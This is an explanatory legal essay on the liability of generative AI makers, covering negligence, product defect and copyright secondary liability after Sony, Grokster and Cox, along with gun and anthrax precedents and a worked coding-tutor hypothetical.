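# Judging a generative AI tool by its outputs, its foreseeable uses or its design

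## Judging by the output, the use or the design

Generative AI tools, such as chatbots, coding assistants and programs that propose new molecules, make new text, code, images or designs on request. Ordinary law already covers people who use these tools to do harm, such as a thief who plans a theft with a chatbot. There is much less agreement about how far the tool's maker should also be held responsible.

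An AI tool cannot be held legally responsible, so responsibility has to fall on a person or company. In early 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, consulted on a draft statement of English law that starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*. In the United States, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Much of the field is still left to tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which an injured person sues for compensation. How tort law applies to AI is unclear enough that legal scholars are drafting the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project the institute's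 council approved in October 2024.

Courts, legislators and AI companies judge the makers of generative AI tools in roughly three ways. An output-level standard is based on the content the tool produces, regardless of who asked for it or why. A use-level standard is based on what people do with the tool, so far as the maker intended it, knew of it or could foresee it. A design-level standard is based on the maker's own choices in building, testing and releasing the tool, apart from any one output or use.

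### A coding tutor and a theft

A hypothetical from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how the standards can lead to different conclusions. An AI model teaches programming so well, tailoring each lesson to the student, that a complete novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the funds. Suppose also that no single lesson is objectionable, that anyone could foresee some student turning to theft, and that the maker could have monitored conversations for signs of a planned break-in but did not.

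Someone applying an output-level standard would read the transcript and find explanations of how wallets store keys, how programs check passwords and why those checks sometimes fail, much like those in a university course. By that standard, the maker is not at fault. A stricter output rule could forbid explaining why password checks fail, but the maker would then have to withhold that explanation from people who repair the checks too.

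Theft is a wrongful use, so under a use-level standard the maker's liability depends on how close a connection the rule requires between maker and thief. The maker is not liable if it must have intended the theft or known of this pupil's plan. If the rule requires only that thefts of this kind were foreseeable in general, the maker could be liable, and so could anyone else who teaches programming. Ramakrishnan finds it "highly implausible" that a developer should be liable just because its release made the theft possible, and expects virtually all courts to agree.

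Judging the design means examining the maker's choice to omit monitoring, which would have been the same choice had every pupil been honest. The questions are how much monitoring would have cost, how many honest pupils it would have interrupted, and whether it would have detected this one. If the pupil asked on Friday how to get into a named person's wallet, a cheap filter would probably have caught him, and the maker has a weak defence. If he didn't mention his target, the maker has a decent defence, although the victim has lost just as much.

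### Content, state of mind and timing

Arguments about AI rules tend to treat several questions as one. One example is the slogan "regulate use, not development". Perault (2025) defends this position for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, arguing that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. This position addresses what to examine, but not what the maker must have known or whether anyone should check the tool before its release.

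A court or regulator can examine a tool's output, what the user did with it, or the tool's design, including how the maker built, tested and released it. It can require intent, knowledge or foreseeability on the maker's part, or no particular state of mind. It can also judge before release or after harm. These three choices vary independently. For example, a legislature can require a test before release, and a jury can ask years later why the maker skipped one; both are judgments about design. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as separate from which harm a law addresses and whom it targets.

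Separating the questions helps to show what people disagree about. Someone who thinks it unfair to blame the tutor's maker for a theft it never heard of is objecting to foreseeability as the required state of mind. That objection does not apply to a rule that would have required the maker to install monitoring before the first pupil enrolled.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes an alternative to the usual options of regulating models or regulating uses. Its rules for the most advanced AI would cover large developers as companies, perhaps once their yearly research spending passes some level. Regulators would then examine the company's procedures as a whole, including matters that are not properties of any model, such as protection against sabotage by its own staff. This approach extends a design-level standard to the company.

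### Negligence and the alternatives to it

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan says it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. He is also its leading defender in this field, which may bias his comparisons with the alternatives. The wallet's owner would have to prove duty, breach and causation.

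Duty is the obligation to take care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes it by default to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The duty mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and is much narrower for purely financial loss or emotional injury. Judges also make exceptions on policy grounds. For instance, a car dealer has no duty to find out whether a customer holds a valid licence, and a court might well rule similarly on a programming tutor.

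Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Courts give a lot of weight to industry practice, so if rival tutoring companies monitor for planned break-ins, a company that does not will struggle to justify its failure to do so.

Causation is harder to prove. The owner must show that the theft would not have happened without the tutor, and that the maker's carelessness made the difference because monitoring would have stopped this pupil. Courts sometimes relax this burden. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The pupil's crime does not automatically relieve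 the maker of liability. The modern trend, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is that a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies that publicly warn of misuse would find it hard to argue that they could not foresee it, though some courts have shielded manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm he causes even if he took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour who must pay for harm caused by rubble from his dynamite or a bite from his pet tiger, however careful he was. Weil would extend the rule to frontier AI, but Ramakrishnan objects that this would discourage makers from offering abilities that mostly benefit other people.

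A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan. The injured person often shows one by pointing to a safer design that was reasonably available. In California, once the injured person proves that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors weigh how severe and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. Product makers must also design against reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes this duty in arguing that courts should look at the developer's concrete choices instead of the AI's inscrutable "mind".

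All this assumes that an AI model is a product. A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot is one, but the question remains unsettled. Ramakrishnan also doubts that "design" is the right word, because training is an automated search that finds the model's internal numbers by trial and error, and a failure by staff to watch for misuse is not part of a design. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, partly addresses these doubts. It would declare the most advanced AI models to be products and list control mechanisms, safety and security protocols and pre-release testing among the factors for deciding whether a model is defective.

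Secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. The wallet's owner would claim that the pupil did the wrong and that the maker shares responsibility for it, whereas in a negligence suit she accuses the maker of its own carelessness. For secondary liability, courts usually require more than foreseeability, such as knowledge of the wrong or a deliberate contribution to it.

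### Why a generative tool is unlike a hammer or a book

A hammer has no content to judge by an output-level standard, and its maker doesn't see what happens to it after a shop sells it. A book has content, but every buyer gets the same text, which a lawyer can read in full before printing.

A generative tool composes its answer for one person. According to *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024), one ability that earlier software lacked is adapting to a user's conversation in a way that seems human. Nobody can review the answers beforehand because they do not exist until somebody asks. In the tutor's case, the danger also came from how the lessons fit the pupil, which a reviewer reading one lesson at a time would miss.

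The maker of a generative AI tool can often monitor and change it after release, whereas a hammer's maker has little to decide after the sale. If the tutor's maker leaves a known problem alone for another month, that is a decision, and a court can ask whether it was careful.

A general-purpose model also has an enormous range of uses. Its maker has to think about fraud, hacking, poisons and many other misuses, while the maker of a self-driving system has to think about misuse of cars. Ramakrishnan argues that this range makes particular misuses harder to foresee and the risk harder to insure. The maker can be nearly certain that some user will commit a crime with the model's help, but have no idea which crime.

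A maker cannot simply remove the dangerous part of a generative AI tool. Leicht points out in *AI Is Not A Product* that the teaching ability and general knowledge that make a system a good tutor for children also make it useful to criminals. This is truer of general skill than of specific facts. A maker can try to withhold the recipe for a particular poison, but it has no obvious way to make a tutor that explains clearly only to honest people.

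### Hosted and open-weight models

How closely a maker can monitor the use of its model depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on servers the maker controls, which users reach through a website or a programming interface. The maker can log requests, look for suspicious patterns, check users' identities, retrain the model when a flaw appears and close accounts. Users still find prompts that get around the safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the best-protected ones take longer to break.

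The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards out, and the maker cannot recall the copies. Ramakrishnan notes that open weights also have real benefits, because outside researchers can study the model's inner workings, which hosted access mostly prevents, and power over the technology is less concentrated in a few firms.

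If the coding tutor were open-weight, nobody could blame its maker for failing to monitor a copy on the pupil's own computer. A design-level inquiry would have to examine the maker's choices before release: what it trained the tutor to do, how hard it tested the safeguards, and whether it should have published the weights at all. The available evidence would also differ, because a hosted service may hold logs of the pupil's conversations, while the victim of an attack that used an open-weight model may never be able to prove which model it was. As Ramakrishnan observes, developers can therefore benefit from the causation requirement by choosing the riskier kind of release.

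### Rare and very large harm

A catastrophic-misuse capability is an ability that could let a user cause mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) name cyberattacks and the misuse of bioweapons among the dangers, and describe the effectiveness of the various legal remedies as uncertain. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously surely belongs in this category, but other cases are less clear. Finding flaws in sophisticated code, for example, is a step towards such an attack, but defenders also need to do it.

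Such cases should be judged by uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what a person could do without it. If the novice could have learned the tricks from a free course in the same few weeks, the tutor gave him little uplift. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026, Ramakrishnan notes, the company reported that one of its models had reached that point.

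Liability handles frequent, small harms fairly well. If an AI tutor's pupils steal $10,000 from each of a thousand wallets a year, the maker faces at most $10 million a year in claims. The maker can pay, an insurer can price the risk, and the pattern of claims shows where to improve the tool. A disaster that may never happen provides no such history of claims, and if it does happen, the maker may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay for the harm it caused.

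Ramakrishnan gives figures for a maker with $5 billion in assets whose model could contribute to a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns below multiply these figures, assuming that whenever the catastrophe occurs, the maker must pay and loses all its assets.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
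| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

A maker that considers only its own costs will stop at the basic programme, because the advanced one costs another $40 million and saves the maker only $25 million, although it saves everyone else far more. The comprehensive programme has by far the lowest total cost to society. A richer company would choose a more extensive programme than the basic one, but any company's financial interests diverge from society's once the possible damage exceeds what it owns.

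Judges sometimes widen the gap by limiting a company's liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" liability would be unfair. Van der Merwe and colleagues think an obvious remedy is to set requirements that apply before any harm occurs, when the company still has the money to comply.

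## Copyright liability for recorders, file-sharing software and internet access

American courts have been deciding for more than forty years when a company that supplies a copying technology is liable for its customers' illegal copying. Most of the answer is now in three Supreme Court decisions, about a video recorder, file-sharing software and an internet provider. All three concern contributory infringement, the form of secondary liability for helping someone else infringe a copyright. Congress never wrote it into the Copyright Act, so judges developed it from general legal principles. They also recognise vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop.

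### A video recorder with lawful uses

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They wanted damages, Sony's profits and an order against making or selling the machine, but sought nothing from its users. Each side surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) reports the results. Most owners mainly used the machine to tape a programme, watch it once and erase it, which is called time-shifting. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners did this at least half the time. Many also kept libraries of tapes.

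The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the case against Sony rested solely on its having sold recorders when it should have known that some buyers would copy illegally. He found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis, so he turned to patent law. Under patent law, someone who sells a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary item with substantial lawful uses, is not liable when a buyer uses it to infringe a patent. Otherwise the patent's owner would gain control over goods that the patent does not cover. Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim. The studios together owned well under 10% of television programming, and a victory for them would have affected the producers and viewers of all the rest.

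A recorder therefore needed only to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting was such a use. Many copyright owners did not mind it, as representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified. The Court held that even time-shifting without permission was fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without the owner's consent. The justices declined to say how much lawful use a product needs.

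Sony also knew very little about its customers, because its only contact with them was at the moment of sale. Stevens noted that it was not supplying identified people it knew were repeatedly infringing copyright. He did not have to decide whether Sony would have been liable if it had been.

### Software promoted for piracy

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Film studios and record companies sued both. According to Justice David Souter's opinion in *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works, and the companies conceded that most downloads were infringing.

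The lower courts nonetheless ruled for the companies, reasoning that the software had lawful uses and that, because it used no central server, neither company knew of a particular infringement when it could have acted. This reading of the Betamax case gave makers a reason to design software that kept them from learning of specific infringements.

All nine justices rejected it. Souter explained that the 1984 decision stopped judges from presuming bad intent from the product alone but still let them consider other evidence of it. This case had plenty of such evidence. StreamCast had tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that was then losing in court, and described its program in a proposed advertisement as the "#1 alternative to Napster". Its chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued, because a lawsuit would put the company in the news.

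Under the resulting inducement rule, anyone who distributes a device with the aim of promoting infringement, and shows that aim through words or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that follows. Souter also held it against the companies that they had not tried to filter out copyrighted files and that their advertising income rose with use. Without the other evidence, neither fact would have been enough for liability, and neither would ordinary acts such as offering technical support. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without itself finding the companies liable.

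A company can easily avoid the rule by controlling what its marketing staff write. Another firm could have released identical software and caused just as much copying without writing anything incriminating. That firm's liability would have depended on how much lawful use the Betamax test required, which the majority did not decide.

### An internet provider with 163,148 notices

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Sony returned to the U.S. Supreme Court four decades after the Betamax case, this time as a copyright owner. Its music arm and other record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. A contractor for the record companies traced illegal file-sharing to particular connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Cox warned subscribers after a second notice, suspended them after more, and considered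 ending their service after thirteen. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. That figure and the 32 terminations could both be accurate if warnings deter most people and a few persist.

A jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe is enough for liability. It rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, so it threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new calculation of damages. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court overturned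 the finding of contributory infringement as well.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. It sold internet access, which has many lawful uses, and it had discouraged infringement. Thomas wrote that a provider is not liable merely for knowing of infringement and doing too little to prevent it.

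The law professor Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that this seems to end a test the appeals courts had applied for over fifty years, which held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

Sony's best statutory argument relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives internet providers a "safe harbour", a defence available to those that adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sony argued that Congress would have had no reason to create this defence if providers were not otherwise liable. Thomas answered that a defence does not create liability, and that under the act a provider's failure to qualify for it does not count against its other defences.

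This is a narrow use-level standard, because the supplier is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended that infringement. Foreseeability, or even actual knowledge, is not enough. Under the same rule, the owner of the stolen wallet would have to prove that the coding tutor's maker had promoted theft or built a tutor with no significant lawful use.

### Whether the rule rewards doing nothing

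Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She imagined a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new internet connection because a stricter provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop could sell him one without risking liability. Cox could also stop issuing warnings and suspensions. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would have no effect under such a rule, which would remove an incentive Congress had created for providers to act.

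Opponents of wider liability reply that it would fall on people who have done nothing wrong. An infringement notice identifies an internet connection, which may serve a family, a student dormitory or a smaller provider with thousands of customers of its own. Cox cannot tell which user copied the song. Its main sanction is to cut off everyone on the connection, and a company that faces up to $150,000 in damages for each work will be tempted to do so on weak evidence. The studios in the Betamax case likewise asked for an order that would have taken recorders away from people taping a baseball game. Souter similarly defended the 1984 rule as leaving "breathing room for innovation".

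The reply is persuasive for an internet provider. It is weaker where a supplier can see who is misusing a service and stop that person without disturbing anyone else. The company behind a hosted AI model can often refuse one request or close one account. Thomas stressed that internet providers cannot tell users apart or directly control what they do, but his test does not depend on either fact, so a supplier that can easily identify and stop misusers gets the same protection as Cox.

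Sotomayor would have kept open other grounds of liability, including aiding and abetting, which she thought could apply when a supplier knows enough about a particular wrongdoer. Cox still won under her approach because it knew which connections were used to infringe but not who was using them. The shop in her example would be liable. The drawback of her approach, which the lower courts also encountered in *Grokster*, is that a supplier can reduce its exposure by learning less.

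Some trial judges have already found limits to the majority's rule. Six days after the decision, a federal judge in California let a photographer's suit against Twitter, now X, go forward. The photographer said the company had ignored more than 100 notices he had sent about his pictures. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), a law firm's review of the early rulings, the judge distinguished the case from Cox because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to make companies respond to notices, but it is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough for liability. The ruling may not last, because it came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

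### A ban on tools built to break copy protection

Congress chose a different standard for tools that defeat copy protection, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which comes from the same 1998 act as the safe harbour, bans making, selling or otherwise trafficking in tools primarily designed to get around such protection. It also covers tools with only limited commercial use for anything else, and tools that the seller markets for getting around the protection. The marketing test resembles the inducement rule. The ban on tools primarily designed for circumvention is a rule about design, and a copyright owner can invoke it without proving that any customer infringed.

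The change of standard can reverse the result. In 2004 a company called 321 Studios defended its DVD-copying software by arguing that customers used it lawfully, for instance to back up discs they owned. A similar argument had succeeded in the Betamax case twenty years earlier, but a federal judge in California held that the customers' uses were irrelevant and ordered the company to stop selling the software.

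Section 1201 also required manufacturers of new VHS recorders to make them respond to a signal that spoils copies of protected tapes. Congress exempted Betamax recorders, which had nearly disappeared from the market by then, unless sales reached 1,000 a year.

These two provisions would work differently for general-purpose AI. A tool for breaking DVD encryption has a narrow function that a judge can recognise. A chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen also writes letters and corrects code, so it is not primarily designed for weapons, and a ban phrased like the one on circumvention tools would not cover it. A rule like the one for VHS recorders, which requires a particular safeguard in every product of a certain type, would cover it, but legislators would need to know which safeguard works.

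Section 1201 separately forbids the act of breaking protection. The publisher Ziff Davis brought a claim under this part against OpenAI, alleging that its web crawlers had ignored robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away. Sidney Stein, the federal judge in New York overseeing a group of suits against OpenAI, dismissed the claim in December 2025. He held that such a file does not control access (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim*, 2025).

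### When the AI system makes the copy

In 1984 Stevens distinguished Sony from a film producer whom the Court had held liable in 1911. The producer had supplied the infringing work itself, whereas Betamax owners chose what to tape and the studios' own broadcasts supplied the programmes. An image generator that draws a famous cartoon character is closer to the film producer than to Sony. The character's owner can accuse the generator's maker of direct infringement, meaning that the maker itself copied the work, and then doesn't have to argue that the maker helped users infringe.

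Direct infringement does not require intent or knowledge. The maker can still argue that the user who typed the prompt made the copy, since American courts generally require that the defendant's own act cause the copying. Courts have not settled how that requirement applies to a system that composes pictures on request. If the argument fails, the maker is judged by the tool's output, which a court compares with the original. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026), that comparison raises no new legal question. It is hard, however, to prove that an output derives from one particular work among perhaps billions in the training data when many others show the same subject. Fictional characters carry the highest risk for makers, because a recognisable depiction may be enough to infringe, whichever picture the system learned from.

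In 2025, copyright owners in the New York litigation could pursue both routes. In April, Stein let news publishers' contributory claims against OpenAI proceed, relying on their examples of infringing outputs and on "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). The New York Times alone had attached more than 100 pages of examples, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) notes. In October, he let a group of authors pursue their claims over ChatGPT's outputs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he cited two outputs about George R.R. Martin's books to show that ChatGPT's outputs could be substantially similar to the novels. In December, he let Ziff Davis's contributory claim proceed under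 a standard that required only that OpenAI knew or should have known of users' infringement.

*Cox* removed that standard three months later. OpenAI asked for judgment on the publishers' contributory claims, and the Times gave up its claim in June 2026, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes Stein's orders from that August. He permanently dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. Neither ruling defeats the argument that an AI company itself infringes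 when its system produces a copy.

The film studios' suit against Midjourney, an image generator, will test which other claims survive *Cox*. In August 2026 the company was trying to use the decision to narrow the case. The studios answered that it leaves room for claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They are right on that point, since inducement is one of the two routes to liability that Thomas preserved. At the end of September the parties were still exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy the image and video data behind five versions of its model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

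The Publishers Weekly article *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that a plaintiff could use the tailoring route against a chatbot, because developers build these systems to fulfil requests such as one for prose in the style of Cormac McCarthy. This argument looks weak, since copyright does not protect a style and a chatbot has a great many lawful uses.

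Plaintiffs may do better by targeting one component of a product. In May 2026 a federal judge in California let authors proceed against the chipmaker NVIDIA over its toolkit for training language models. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit was as general-purpose as Cox's internet service. But the authors challenged a few scripts in the toolkit that they said fetched and prepared a dataset containing pirated books, and the judge found it plausible that those scripts had no lawful use. Frankfurt Kurnit cautions that the authors still have to prove this. The dataset, called the Pile, also contains a lot of other text, which should help NVIDIA later. Almost any general-purpose system passes the Betamax test as a whole, but some of its parts might not, so much will depend on how small a part courts are willing to judge separately.

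Developers have responded to claims over outputs by controlling what users receive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a suit over the training of Anthropic's Claude models on books, the judge assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the works. He noted that software filtered both users' requests to Claude and its answers, and that the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a similar suit over Meta's Llama models, Meta had trained the models further to stop them from reciting protected text. Its expert, using prompts intended to extract the books, could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any one of them. Both companies won on fair use for the training, although Anthropic later agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. Output controls had legal value in both cases, more than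 an internet provider's warnings to customers have under *Cox*.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the host's filters, so changes to the model itself survive release better. Meta, which published Llama's weights, had made such changes. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), brought by a music rights society, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, because the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. Clifford Chance point out that the court considered the model separately from the ChatGPT service and its filters, and treated what the model could reproduce as evidence of copying during training. An English court did not rule on outputs in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) because the photo agency dropped those claims before the trial ended. As of July 2026, no American court had reached a final decision on an AI company's copyright liability.

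### Where mass-casualty misuse differs

*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not bind a judge hearing a negligence suit over deaths. Its reasoning could still appeal to that judge, because AI companies can also say that most of their customers are honest. But the justices in all three cases were weighing a useful technology against lost income from films and music, which affects how far the reasoning should apply to a suit over deaths.

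The sums in copyright cases are much smaller. Cox could have owed at most about $1.5 billion under the statute, for more than ten thousand works, while Ramakrishnan's hypothetical catastrophe costs $200 billion. A rule that sometimes lets a careless supplier escape liability is tolerable when the mistake costs record companies some licence fees, but much harder to defend when one mistake could cost more than the supplier is worth.

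Money also repairs most of the harm from copying. Damages and an order against further copying put a film studio roughly where it would have been without the infringement, but no court can do the same for people killed by a pathogen. The Betamax rule lets a product reach the market and leaves courts to deal with infringers afterwards, which makes sense only if a later remedy does some good.

Copyright owners can also sue the individual file-sharers, though this remedy is poor. Thomas accepted that such suits do little to curb infringement, and Souter thought that effective enforcement against all file-sharers might be impossible. Still, each file-sharer causes a small part of the loss, and a court can make many of them pay something. A person who uses an AI model to kill thousands may be dead, in prison or never identified, and almost certainly could not pay for more than a tiny part of the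 damage. If the maker also owes nothing, because it never intended the attack, the victims and the public bear nearly all of the loss.

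## Guns and instruction manuals used in crimes

American courts have heard many suits, most of them about guns, over deaths that a product's users caused. A pistol used in a murder has usually worked as its maker intended. The same can be true of written instructions, which may be most dangerous when accurate. These suits suggest how a court might treat an AI company whose model followed a killer's requests without malfunctioning.

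### Two tests for a defective design

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. California's jurors apply the risk-utility test when they weigh a design's risks against its benefits. In many states the injured person must also point to a reasonable alternative design. A car that catches fire in a minor collision would probably fail both tests.

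A gun easily passes the first test because buyers expect it to fire when somebody pulls the trigger, and the expectations of the person it is aimed at do not count. Ramakrishnan cites a suit against a fertilizer maker over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the expectations that mattered were those of the people hurt.

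A similar conflict could arise over an AI model. Suppose a developer could train an open-weight model so that nobody could use it to cause a pandemic, but the training would also make it worse at legitimate biology. Many biologists would prefer the model without this training. A test based on buyers' expectations gives the biologists' preference more weight than the safety of everyone a pandemic could kill.

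The risk-utility test counts harm to bystanders, so it gives a shooting victim a better argument. She might argue that the gun should have had a lock that only its owner could open, which would help her if the shooter stole the gun. If he bought it, she would have to argue that nobody should sell such guns at all, and courts rarely accept that. The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, a summary of case law that judges often follow, leaves open the possibility that a very dangerous product with little social value is defective even if no safer version exists. A general-purpose chatbot has too many lawful uses to meet that description.

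The duty to design for foreseeable misuse works well for accidents. A chair maker should assume that people will stand on the seat, and a sturdier chair prevents the injury. Crime is foreseeable in the same sense, since any large gun maker can be sure that somebody will commit murder with one of its guns. But courts have been much less willing to hold manufacturers responsible for crimes committed with their products.

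A plaintiff who fails to prove that a design was defective may also lose a negligence claim. A California appeals court reasoned in 1998 that General Motors could not have designed its Blazer negligently if the design was not defective. A victim who thinks a company was careless in another way, such as in choosing its dealers, therefore needs a claim that does not depend on the design.

### Why courts find no duty

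Under Section 19 of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably "combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. The tort scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) give the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk. If Duncan then hits someone with the car, Owen cannot escape liability just because he was not driving.

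Read alone, this section would let a jury consider almost any sale to a future criminal. In comment h, an official note to the section, the drafters warn against that, noting that much ordinary commerce creates some risk of misconduct by others. An eye-catching display beside a highway will distract a few drivers, and a few buyers of cars and guns will misuse them. The drafters thought it would be "troublesome" to send juries every claim that a shop should have screened its customers better. They wanted a judge to decide first, on grounds of public policy, whether the seller owed any duty. The rule that car dealers need not check that a buyer has a driving licence came from this kind of review.

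A no-duty ruling covers a whole category of cases, so a court can consider the thousands of honest customers whom stricter screening would inconvenience. Jurors see only one dead victim and one sale that the shop could have refused. The disadvantage of a no-duty ruling is that nobody examines whether the particular shop was careless.

Gun makers benefited from such reasoning for decades. In *Mail-Order Gun Kits and Fingerprint-Resistant Pistols*, Edwards (2000) found that until shortly before she wrote, with one exception, courts had rejected negligence and strict liability claims against gun makers over criminal shootings. Three courts had just begun to recognise a duty to market guns carefully.

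Extreme danger can lead to a different result. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and use in a murder. Ramakrishnan argues that the same duty should apply to an AI developer whose careless storage of a model's weights lets a thief steal them and use the model to kill many people. Product liability would not help those victims, because the developer never sold or distributed the model.

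The anthrax case closely resembles a case of stolen model weights. It is a weaker precedent for a chatbot that a company offers to the public, which looks more like the ordinary commerce described in comment h. The victims' best reply would be that releasing a model that could be misused to catastrophic effect is not ordinary commerce, even if the rest of the company's business is.

### Mexico's suit against gun makers

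Congress settled most of the argument over guns with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. Giffords' *Federal Law on Immunity Statutes*, a guide from a gun-control group, explains that the act generally bars civil suits against licensed gun makers, importers and dealers over other people's crimes with their products. The act has six exceptions, of which three matter here:

- Negligent entrustment covers a seller that supplies a gun to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. This exception rarely reaches manufacturers. According to Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, an Illinois judge dismissed such a claim against Smith & Wesson in April 2025 because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that it was the seller at the wholesale and retail level.
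- Victims can sue over a defective design, but if the person who fired the gun did so deliberately and criminally, the act treats that crime as the only cause of the injury. Congress thus removed criminal shootings from the misuse that a gun's designer must answer for.
- The "predicate" exception covers a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby caused the harm.

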